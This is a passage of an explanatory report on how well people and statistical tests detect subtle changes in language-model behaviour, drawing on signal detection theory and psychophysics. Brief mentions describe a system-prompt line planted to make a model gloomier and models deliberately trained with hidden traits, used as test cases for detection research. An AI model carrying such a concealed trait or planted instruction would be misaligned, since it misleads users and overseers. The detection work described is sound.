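# Whether expert and incentivised evaluators detect subtler changes in AI model behaviour

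## What does it mean to notice that a model's behaviour has changed?

Most people use large language models, which are programs that write text, through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The provider can change the service at any time, with or without an announcement. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that almost every widely used model has drawn complaints that it has got worse. Some of those complaints are right, though other people using the same service in the same week may notice nothing.

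An evaluator is anyone who judges a model's outputs, whether or not for a living, and some may be better than others at noticing changes. A specialist in the subject might catch what a casual user misses, and so might someone who has used the model every day for a year or whose income depends on it. But such people may only be readier to say that something is off. Few experiments have tested this directly by altering a model and checking who notices. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as picking the better of two answers or telling AI text from human text, and it is easy to infer too much from those results.

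### Why one prompt gets many answers

At each step, a model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random according to them. It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support system with four possible next steps: looking up the order (64% probability), escalating the case (20%), asking a clarifying question (14%) and denying the request (2%).

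A customer can get the denial even when nothing has changed. If a thousand customers sent the same request, about nineteen would get a denial, and one customer who sent it fifty times would have a 62% chance of seeing at least one. If the operator doubles the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, denials in the toy system rise to 8% and look-ups fall to 45%. The system has changed, but the look-up is still the most likely answer. A single answer, whether odd or normal, is therefore weak evidence of whether the system has changed.

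A model's behaviour has changed if the distribution of its outputs for the same inputs has shifted, whatever the cause. The shift may be in capability, style or conduct.

Language models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which engineers sent one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because server load varied. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware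 adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the scores. With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. An unchanged service's distribution of answers therefore includes this kind of variation.

A model's answers can also change in ways that its average score does not show. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of two small open models, sampling each test question several times. After a minor update, 21% of the questions showed a reliable change, and after a generational one, 28% did. Accuracy rose on many questions and fell on many others, and these changes largely cancelled out, leaving a net gain in average accuracy. Two users can therefore give opposite accounts of the same update and both be right. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes. It is not known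 whether the largest models behave this way, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) also found that individual answers got worse under updates that can raise the average.

### Where a change can enter

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use that phrase for a change that materially affects what users meet and that the provider does not disclose. They sort changes into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people reach it. A slightly finer division is more useful to someone trying to work out what happened:

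- The weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training. Further training alters them, and so does quantization, which stores them at lower precision to save memory.
- The serving hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in responses from batch size, the number of graphics processors and the processor version alone.
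- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message.
- The settings, such as temperature or the amount of computation allowed per answer.
- The surrounding software, including safety filters, document retrieval, tools, and the routing that determines which model receives a message.

A shared name is weak evidence that two models are the same. Abraham and Bucknall document that DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while putting out ten releases under it. A model can also differ between hosts on the same day. For example, Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not.

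"The same inputs" includes the same user history, but not the operator's system prompt, which counts as part of the system. If an assistant carries notes from last week's conversation into today's, its input has changed even if the user types the same words. Someone who gets a different answer because of those notes has noticed a real difference, but the model's behaviour has not changed.

### Detecting, preferring, describing, explaining

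People who say they noticed a change may be claiming any of several things, including that outputs now differ from earlier ones (detection) or that one version is better (preference). A person can detect that answers have become shorter and not mind. Someone who consistently prefers one version in a blind comparison, without knowing which version produced which answer, must be detecting some difference. But that person usually has both answers on the screen, whereas a user whose assistant changed overnight has only a memory of the old one. A preference experiment can therefore show that a difference is perceptible without showing whether anyone would notice it in ordinary use.

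People's judgements of a model's quality can change even when the model does not. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, call a tie or mark both as bad. They kept only pairs of models with fixed versions. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Visitors may have begun to ask harder questions, but the rise remained after controls for language, content and difficulty. Those controls relied on tags because the vote log holds no prompt text. Nobody asked the voters whether a model had changed, so this is evidence only about their verdicts. Still, a person who concludes from disappointing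 answers that a model has got worse may be noticing a change in their own standard.

Public reactions to updates are even harder to interpret. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examines Reddit discussions around major releases and finds that people responded to access, trust, continuity and emotional attachment as well as capability. They already knew from the announcement that the model was new, so they didn't have to detect the change themselves. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of negative reviews of a social chatbot app, reviewers often compared newer versions with earlier ones, but they complained about advertisements and login failures as well as declines in conversation and memory. A drop in ratings after an update is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone detected a change in behaviour.

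Describing a change means saying what is different. Evaluators sometimes report that a model "feels off" but can't say how. An experiment on vision suggests caution about dismissing such reports. In *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, Howe and Webb (2014) showed ten people pairs of portraits of the same woman, one after the other. In 100 pairs, one of nine features had changed, such as her hat or her earrings; in 40 pairs, none had. On average, the observers detected 73 of the 100 changes and correctly named 60, so they detected 13 without naming them. Howe and Webb estimated that 8.7 of these were lucky guesses, based on how often people reported a change in the unaltered pairs. The remaining average of 4.3 was reliably above zero.

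People can probably detect a change without being able to describe it, but the effect was small. In an earlier experiment that Howe and Webb discuss, the people who "sensed" changes before seeing them also tended to report more changes when there were none, as one would expect if they were simply answering on less evidence.

Naming the cause is the hardest of the four, and for outsiders it is often impossible. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the system answering a request is the one described in the safety evaluation. For closed services, they could not tell a change in the model from a change in its deployment. Automated measurement has the same limitation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found clear shifts in how severely language models graded essays across five version changes, but could attribute them only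 to the weights and serving software together. A user who says the provider has quantized the model is guessing about the cause, even if the change is real, and a wrong guess doesn't show that the user failed to detect a change.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering, separates an evaluator's ability to detect a change from their readiness to report one. Each comparison of outputs leaves the evaluator with some impression of difference, which varies even when nothing has changed, because outputs vary. The impressions from unchanged cases can be drawn as one bell curve, and those from changed cases as a second, overlapping curve shifted slightly towards greater difference. The evaluator reports a change whenever the impression passes a certain point, called the criterion, which can be anywhere on the scale.

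Two proportions describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of real changes that the evaluator reports. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of unchanged cases in which the evaluator reports a change anyway. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, set out the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

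c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is zero when the evaluator cannot tell changed cases from unchanged ones. The value of c is positive for an evaluator who is reluctant to report a change and negative for one who reports changes readily.

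Take two imaginary evaluators, Ruth and Omar, who each judge 100 changed and 100 unchanged cases.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 75% |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.98 |
| Changes reported, of 200 cases | 100 | 165 |
| Correct judgements, of 200 cases | 120 | 115 |

Anyone who counted only the real changes would think Omar far sharper. He catches 90 of them to Ruth's 60. But he also reports a change in three out of four cases where there is none, and he is right slightly less often overall. If he moved his criterion to Ruth's neutral position and kept his sensitivity, he would score about 62% hits and 38% false alarms, which is very nearly her result. Even the small gap in d′ may be nothing, since with this many cases its standard error is roughly 0.28. (The formulas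 also assume that the two curves have the same bell shape and spread. Where they don't, a shift in criterion alone can move d′ a little.)

One correct complaint is weak evidence that a user can reliably detect changes in a model's behaviour. A user who posted about a real regression on the day it happened has one hit. To judge their sensitivity, we also need to know how often they posted when nothing had changed, and hardly anyone records that.

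People who say they noticed nothing may also have detected something. Nartker and colleagues ran vision experiments with 25,000 people, showing most of them something unexpected during another task and then asking whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 28.6% of those shown an unexpected red line said no, but 63.6% of that group correctly chose whether it had been on the left or right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, 71% of people shown an unexpected stimulus said yes, as did 7% of those shown none, which gives a c of 0.45, a clear reluctance to say yes. Asking "Did you notice anything?" is a poor way to measure detection, whether people are biased towards yes or no. Forced-choice tests largely avoid this problem and can also measure a detection threshold, the size of change at which a person reaches a stated level of accuracy, such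 as 75% correct.

### What training, practice and stakes would have to raise

An expert evaluator has specialised training, in the subject or in judging itself. A practised evaluator has used AI models repeatedly over a long period, with or without formal training. An incentivised evaluator stands to gain or lose from the judgement or from the model's behaviour. One person can be all three, such as a translator who has worked with the same model daily for two years and is paid by the page. Expertise, practice or incentives help an evaluator detect subtler changes only if they raise d′, not just the number of hits.

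Training could make experts better than lay readers at noticing changes in a model's answers. A pharmacologist can recognise a wrong drug dose that a lay reader couldn't tell from a right one. This advantage should be roughly limited to the expert's subject, and there is no obvious reason for a pharmacologist to be better at noticing a shift in tone.

Practice could help people allow for the normal variation in a model's answers. Someone who has read thousands of them knows that the model occasionally refuses a routine request, and does not mistake one refusal for an update. This should mainly mean fewer false alarms for the same number of hits. Long use also gives people a memory of the old version to compare against. But it may make them harsher too. Chen and colleagues found that the same voter (identified, imperfectly, by network address) judged unchanged models more harshly over time.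 They point out that this could come from a higher standard of acceptance or from closer scrutiny that finds more flaws in the same answer. Of the two, only closer scrutiny might improve detection.

Stakes may lead an evaluator to read more closely or to read more answers, though they add no knowledge. If the answers are independent and the evaluator pools them perfectly, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so Ruth's 0.51 on one answer becomes about 1.0 on four. Anyone else given the same four answers might do as well. Stakes also affect the criterion, which people adjust to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. A contractor who would lose a client over a missed change, and loses nothing by a false report, has good reason to report a change on weak evidence. Hits and false alarms then both rise while d′ stays the same.

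## How small a change can statistical tests of the outputs find?

No evaluator can reliably detect a shift smaller than the ordinary variation among the answers they have read. Statistical tests give an idea of how much evidence of a change the outputs contain, and so of where that limit lies. In all the studies below, software does the detecting, so the results provide a standard to compare people against but don't directly measure how well people do.

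### Counting one behaviour

Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests, and 10% after an update. A tester who compares the two refusal rates needs roughly this many answers from each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real change. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 430.

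| Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 70 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |

Most users have far fewer conversations. Someone with 40 before the update and 40 after should expect about two refusals before and about four after. If such users counted refusals perfectly and reported a change whenever the count rose by two or more, 58% would detect the doubling. But 21% would also report a change when there was none, which puts their sensitivity (d′) at about 1.0. About a quarter would see no rise in refusals despite the doubled rate.

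Real users have a harder task than this, because few of them decide in advance what to count. Someone who watches 20 unrelated behaviours, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the 20 behaviours, which raises the number of answers needed from 430 to about 820.

A change concentrated in one kind of task is much easier to find. Suppose the extra refusals all come from requests to translate contracts, which make up a tenth of the traffic, and the refusal rate for those requests rises from 5% to 55%. The overall rate still goes from 5% to 10%, but about 15 contract requests to each version are now enough to detect the change. A legal translator would make that many within a few dozen conversations. Someone with mixed use would need about 150 conversations with each version, and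 would also have to think of looking at the contracts separately. So a specialist may notice a change first simply because of what they ask the model to do.

### Comparing whole answers

A test that counts only refusals ignores everything else in the answers. In the toy customer-support system described earlier, doubling the temperature raised denials from 2% to 8% and also changed how often the system took each of the other three steps. An observer who knew the old and new rates exactly would need about 60 answers to detect the change with 80% power by counting only denials, and about 30 by counting all four steps.

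Nobody knows the exact probabilities of every possible answer from a real model, so a tester has to compare samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this with nothing but the text:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and collect several answers to each from a reference version and from the service under test.
2. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
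3. Average this similarity over pairs within the reference sample, over pairs within the test sample, and over pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the cross-sample average. The result is a distance between the versions, called the maximum mean discrepancy.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the reference version, to see what distances arise by chance. Report a change if the real distance is larger than 95% of them.

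If answers match at 40% of positions within each sample but at 34% across samples, the distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.68 = 0.12. The distance should be close to zero for an unchanged model.

In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with 10 answers each, giving 250 answers for each side of the comparison, and cut the answers off at 50 tokens. They altered five open models by quantizing them or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the text recognisable later. The test had a median power of 77.4%, which with 5% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of about 2.4. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which are commonly used to serve models. The test also detected light further training more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

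In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. These audits were easy because anyone can generate a reference sample from published weights. With a closed model, the only reference is a set of answers saved before the change, and ordinary users rarely have 250 answers to a fixed set of prompts.

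A cruder method is to reduce each text to a number, such as its word count, and compare the distributions. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. The study mixed texts from two older OpenAI models in varying proportions, to imitate a service that had begun sending a few requests to a different model. With 11,000 texts per sample, the test on word counts detected a shift of 3 percentage points in the mix in 97% of comparisons, but never a shift of 2 points. With 22,000 texts, it detected the 2-point shift in 84% of comparisons, but never a 1-point shift. The choice of measure matters a great deal, since a standard readability score failed to reveal even a 10-point shift.

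Dima and colleagues also tried a change that would be hard to see in any single answer. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 reviews of imaginary books, then added a line to its system prompt calling it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", together with an instruction to ignore that line. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, while individual reviews varied by far more than that. By the same arithmetic as before, detecting the shift takes about 190 reviews from each version. (A line calling the model the brightest and happiest ever also made the reviews gloomier.)

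### Choosing the questions

Testers need far fewer answers if they can see the model's probabilities or pick unusually sensitive prompts. Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and averaged the log probabilities over ten requests. They tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes ranging from a single step of further training to severe damage.

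Their measure of success, the AUC, is the chance that a changed version scores higher than an unchanged one. It equals the share of correct answers the method would give in a two-way forced choice, so it can be compared directly with a human detection threshold. Tracking log probabilities scored 0.915, but only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Gao's test scored 0.670 on the same collection, below the 75% often used to define a person's threshold, though many of the changes were extremely small.

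Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do nearly as well with output text alone. They used prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a slight change in the scores can turn an even split between those tokens into a single repeated answer, whereas it has no visible effect if one token is the clear favourite. Five such prompts, asked three times each and compared with 50 stored answers per prompt, gave an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 for a single step of further training. When the researchers monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days, 8 showed a lasting change. A public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the provider had redirected requests for one model to a newer, larger one.

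Fifteen one-token answers can reveal a change that a user would miss in hundreds of conversations. The advantage comes from the prompts, which are meaningless fragments that nobody would type in ordinary use.

Someone who runs a fresh test every day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that instead accumulates evidence as e-values, statistics that remain valid however often the tester checks them. A user who wonders every morning whether the model has got worse doesn't correct for repeated checking.

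### Changes that an average hides

The tests described so far check whether a model has changed overall. *Beyond the Mean* tests for change on each question in a benchmark, using the reliable change index. Clinical psychologists use this index to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. In the paper, the index is the change in the share of correct answers to a question, divided by the standard error of that change. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable. With ten answers per question from each version, a shift of two answers in ten was enough to count.

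The 21% and 28% of changed questions mentioned earlier come from this measure. The updates, from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3, raised average accuracy by only 1.6 and 2.8 points. The comparison with a single run at temperature zero was made only for the Llama pair. The single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

The 21% and 28% figures are less reliable than they appear. The index uses one standard error for all questions, although answers vary most on questions of middling difficulty. If a model gets a question right half the time and does not change, the number of correct answers in two sets of ten will still differ by two or more about half the time. The paper also gives two counts of changed questions for Llama, 426 in one place and 591 in another, and the higher count would be 30% of the benchmark. Still, the typical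 reliable change was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, and chance seldom produces shifts that large.

The changes also differed by subject. Among the questions that could show a change, Llama lost more than it gained in physics and gained more than it lost in economics, law and psychology. Qwen got worse in law. A physicist and an economist might therefore give opposite accounts of the Llama update.

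Updates can also make a model worse at things the prompt never asked for. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as warning travellers about the weather, and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. They then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama. In 5.9% of comparisons for unstated requirements, the newer version met the requirement over 20% less often, almost twice the share for stated requirements. For example, when the prompt did not ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was on average 48% less likely to give them than the May version. A developer who tests only for stated requirements would miss such changes, and although someone reading the answers could notice them, Yang and colleagues warn that looking over a few examples is not a dependable check.

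### Describing the difference automatically

A distance or a p-value does not show what has changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic ways to identify the changes. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other passes the answers through a separate model and looks for internal features that are active more often for one model's answers. Kempf and colleagues then used a language model to check the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts.

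Both methods found an undocumented formatting difference between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and mathematical typesetting in 5.2% and 11.1%. By the formula above, a tester who already knew what to count would need about 60 answers per version to detect the difference in tables and about 335 to detect the difference in typesetting.

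Both methods missed some changes. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to give risky financial advice, whose answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Only the first method reported the shorter answers, though most readers would presumably notice them at once. Neither method found the hidden trait in another model, which was trained to assume that the user was female. That assumption hardly ever showed in the answers to these prompts, so there was almost nothing to detect.

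### A month of daily questions

Repeated measurement can detect a change in a service even when the service shows users no sign of it. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using their ordinary chat pages. He asked each one to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States, and to rate 15 hypothetical reforms.

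On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 was more neutral than usual. At its "High" effort setting, the share of actions scored zero was 8.0% on those days, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. Scores at the "Max" setting shifted at the same time. The chat page's appearance, the length of the comments and the model's stated training cutoff did not change. From 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5's scores returned to their usual level. Vasilyev could not establish the cause.

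Detecting a rise from 0.3% to 8% takes about 100 scores per version. Each setting produced 80 scores a day, although scores given together in one answer are not independent. Someone who asked about one or two presidents that week would have had almost no chance of noticing the rise.

Vasilyev picked out the five odd days after seeing the data, which exaggerates how unusual they look. So he also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, using a permutation test. This test reshuffles the days between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone gives as large a gap. The groups differed on 11 of 12 measures at the 5% level, even though the first group included four ordinary days, which would tend to shrink the gap.

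He also found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote comments about 16% longer on six days when it reported a later training cutoff. Comments from Mistral's chatbot became about three times as long after a migration that users saw mainly as a renamed menu option.

### Whether the difference matters

A test that finds a difference between two versions doesn't show whether anyone would care about it. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a set of programming problems and found the two only moderately related, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). In one comparison the distance was large, yet both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems. One wrote plausible but incorrect code, and the other wrote gibberish. The two were about equally useless to someone who needed a working program, but a programmer willing to fix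 a faulty draft would have had good reason to complain if the first had turned into the second.

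## How is a person's detection threshold measured?

To find a person's detection threshold, a tester makes changes of known sizes, presents each one many times and records how often the person detects it. These methods come from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a stimulus relates to what people perceive. Psychophysicists have mostly worked with sounds and images. The experiments below concern noise in recorded speech, distortion in pictures and the sentiment of words, so their methods are more useful for language models than their numerical results.

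### Reading a threshold from a curve

Suppose an evaluator compares two batches of a model's answers and must pick the one in which a tester has planted factual errors. With no planted errors, the evaluator can only guess, and will be right half the time. With two errors the evaluator might be right 63% of the time, with four 75%, and with eight 91%. A graph of these percentages against the number of errors is called a psychometric function. If the tester defines the threshold as 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, this evaluator's threshold is four errors.

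Each percentage is uncertain, so testers fit a smooth curve to the results and read the threshold from that. The usual formula, as in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, is:

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

Ψ(x) is the share of correct answers for a change of size x, and F(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the change grows. The guess rate, γ, is 0.5 in this example. The lapse rate, λ, lowers the top of the curve. An evaluator who guesses on 4% of the pairs because of inattention can't get above 98%, however large the change is.

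*Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets the lapse rate, λ, vary between 0 and 0.1 instead of fixing it at zero, because a few lapses can distort the whole fit. An evaluator who concentrates harder than another may lapse less often without being able to detect smaller changes. If the fit ignores lapses, that difference in concentration can look like a difference in sensitivity.

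### Ways to ask the question

In a yes/no test, the evaluator judges one answer or batch at a time and reports whether it comes from the changed version. The tester has to include unchanged cases. Some analysts set the guess rate to zero for such tests, which assumes that nobody reports a change where there is none. Under that assumption, Omar, the imaginary evaluator who reported a change in 75% of unchanged cases, would pass the halfway mark even with no change. It is better to calculate d′ at each size of change and define the threshold as the size at which d′ reaches a set value, such as 1.

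In a two-way forced choice, the evaluator sees one answer from each version and must pick the one from the changed version. Because they have to choose, their readiness to report a change hardly matters. The share of correct choices is Φ(d′ ÷ √2), where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. d′ is divided by √2 because the choice depends on the difference between two impressions, both of which vary. Getting 75% right corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. Ruth, whose d′ was 0.51, would get about 64%.

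The drawback is that the evaluator has to know what to look for. The question "Which answer comes from the changed version?" makes sense only to someone who knows how the old version writes. The tester can ask instead which answer contains more errors, but then the test measures only how well the evaluator detects errors.

Three other procedures avoid this problem, because the evaluator has only to match answers or tell them apart:

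- In a same–different test, the evaluator sees two answers and says whether they come from one version or two.
- In an ABX test, A comes from one version and B from the other, and the evaluator says which of them X matches.
- In a triangle test, two of three answers come from the same version, and the evaluator picks the odd one out.

In audio research, X can be an exact copy of A or B. With a language model, the evaluator could then just match the words, so X has to be a new answer. The evaluator has to distinguish differences between versions from the ordinary variation between answers from the same version. This makes these tests much harder, as the following figures for a d′ of 1 show. They assume an evaluator with no bias who, in the last three tests, judges by how different the answers seem.

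| Procedure | Correct by guessing | Correct at d′ = 1 | Judgements needed to rule out guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 69% | 50 |
| Two-way forced choice | 50% | 76% | 27 |
| ABX | 50% | 58% | 290 |
| Same–different | 50% | 56% | 630 |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 250 |

The last column assumes a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, as the earlier sample sizes did. Someone who scores 42% on a triangle test may be just as sensitive as someone who scores 76% on a forced choice. The same–different test also reintroduces the criterion, since people differ in how far apart two answers must seem before they say "different".

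### Choosing which sizes to show

In the method of constant stimuli, the tester chooses a set of sizes of change in advance and shows each one many times in random order. In *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), five people each judged 20 sizes of image distortion 15 times, making 1,500 forced choices in all. Text takes longer to judge than images. If reading two answers took two minutes, each person's 300 judgements would take ten hours.

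Many of those judgements would also be of little use, because when a tester wants only one point on the curve, a large share of the observations fall far from it (Levitt, 1971, *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*). Pooling all the judgements also hides any change in the person's ability during the test, and an evaluator may well improve while getting used to a model's style.

An adaptive staircase keeps most judgements close to the threshold. In a common version, two correct answers in a row make the next change smaller, and one wrong answer makes it larger. If the chance of a correct answer at a given size is P, the chance of two in a row is P². The size settles where P² = 0.5, so P = 70.7%. The tester continues until the size has switched between falling and rising six or eight times, then averages the sizes at those turning points.

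The staircase gives a lower threshold than the 75% rule does for the same person. In a two-way forced choice, its target of 70.7% correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.77. If sensitivity grows in proportion to the number of planted errors, an evaluator with a threshold of four errors under the 75% rule would have a staircase threshold of just over three. Studies that use different rules can therefore report different thresholds for equally sensitive people.

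Staircases have their own weaknesses. Levitt calculates that a first step twice the ideal size makes the procedure 25% less efficient, while one that is half the ideal size removes nearly all its efficiency. People may also work out the rule and anticipate what comes next. To prevent this, the tester can run two staircases at once and switch between them at random. The only assumption a staircase requires is that larger changes are easier to detect.

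### What could be varied in a language model

A tester who studies hearing can vary loudness in decibels. A language model has no equivalent scale, and the possible substitutes all have problems.

One possibility is the share of answers that come from the altered version, from 0 to 100%, which Dima and colleagues varied in their mixtures of text from two OpenAI models. *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) used a similar blend of male and female attributes to define a just-noticeable difference, though its observers were AI systems. But each answer still comes entirely from one version, so the evaluator has to judge batches of answers, and the threshold depends on the batch size. Suppose Ruth has a d′ of 0.51 on a single altered answer and combines her impressions perfectly. To reach a d′ of 0.95, she would need four answers if all of them came from the altered version, 14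 if half did, and about 350 if a tenth did.

Quantization is a change that a provider might really make, and engineers can apply it to any open model. But it offers only a few uneven steps, such as 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. Even Gao and colleagues' statistical test had much less power to detect a move from 32 to 16 bits than to detect the other alterations they tried. The damage at a given number of bits also depends on the model and the compression method.

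Some services let users set how much computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Labels such as "High" and "Max" put the settings in order but don't show how far apart they are. Higher settings tend to be slower, so the tester has to hide the delay. Otherwise, evaluators may detect the wait rather than any difference in the answers. On easy questions, changing the setting may make no difference to the answers.

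Planted errors give the tester the most control, because the tester knows how many there are and where, and can choose errors that only a specialist would recognise. But ten spelling mistakes and ten wrong drug doses are not changes of the same size, and errors that a person invents may not resemble those a model makes. The result also wouldn't show much about how well an evaluator detects changes in tone or refusals.

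The biggest weakness of all these scales is that equal steps need not be equally noticeable. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison image tests in which people needed another 3.65 levels of distortion to see a difference from level 5, but only 1.37 from level 40. Similarly, *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) includes results showing that people detect smaller differences between correlations in charts when the correlations are already high. Even someone who counted refusals perfectly would have this problem, because they would need far more answers to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 55% than from 5% to 10%.

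Evaluators can be compared fairly if they judge the same changes from the same starting point. If specialists have a threshold of 10% altered answers and lay readers 20%, the specialists detect smaller changes. But this doesn't mean they are twice as sensitive, or that the gap would be the same for another kind of change.

### Noise in recorded speech

Naderi and Möller (2020), in *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, used a staircase to decide whether online workers had suitable conditions for judging speech quality. They first measured thresholds in a laboratory. Listeners heard the same recording twice, once with very little noise (a speech-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels) and once with more (initially 35 decibels). They chose the better one or said they could not detect a difference. After two correct answers in a row, the noisier recording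 became one decibel cleaner, and after a wrong answer it became one decibel noisier. The test ended after seven reversals or 45 pairs, and usually took about ten minutes.

The average threshold of the 19 people in the analysis changed considerably with their surroundings and equipment. It was 9.86 decibels in a silent room and 11.33 with simulated street noise, and 12.4 with loudspeakers and 9.26 with the listeners' own headphones. Such differences could also distort a comparison of AI evaluators if the professionals read two versions side by side on a large screen and the ordinary users scrolled between them on a phone.

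Letting listeners answer "no difference" also made their thresholds depend on their criterion again. A cautious listener would give that answer in cases where a forced guess would often have been right, and would end up with a higher threshold. The recordings went no lower than 35 decibels, so no threshold could exceed 15 decibels, and the average for loudspeakers may be too low.

The staircase test takes ten minutes, which is long for an online task, so the workers instead judged four pairs with a fixed difference of 10, 8 or 6 decibels. All 93 workers then rated 12 kinds of degraded speech, whether or not they had passed, and Naderi and Möller compared their average ratings with those from a standard laboratory test. Under the most lenient rule, which required one correct answer out of four at 10 decibels, the correlation with the laboratory ratings was 0.968 for submissions that passed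 and 0.751 for those that failed. Under the strictest rule, which required three correct at 6 decibels, it was 0.980 for those that passed and 0.920 for those that failed. Naderi and Möller recommended the lenient rule, which 15% of submissions failed, compared with 61% for the strict one.

Four pairs are far too few to measure one person's threshold. Someone who picked at random among the three options would pass the lenient rule 80% of the time and the strict one 11% of the time. Every pair contained a real difference, so the check could not be used to identify people who report differences when there are none.

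### The sentiment of words

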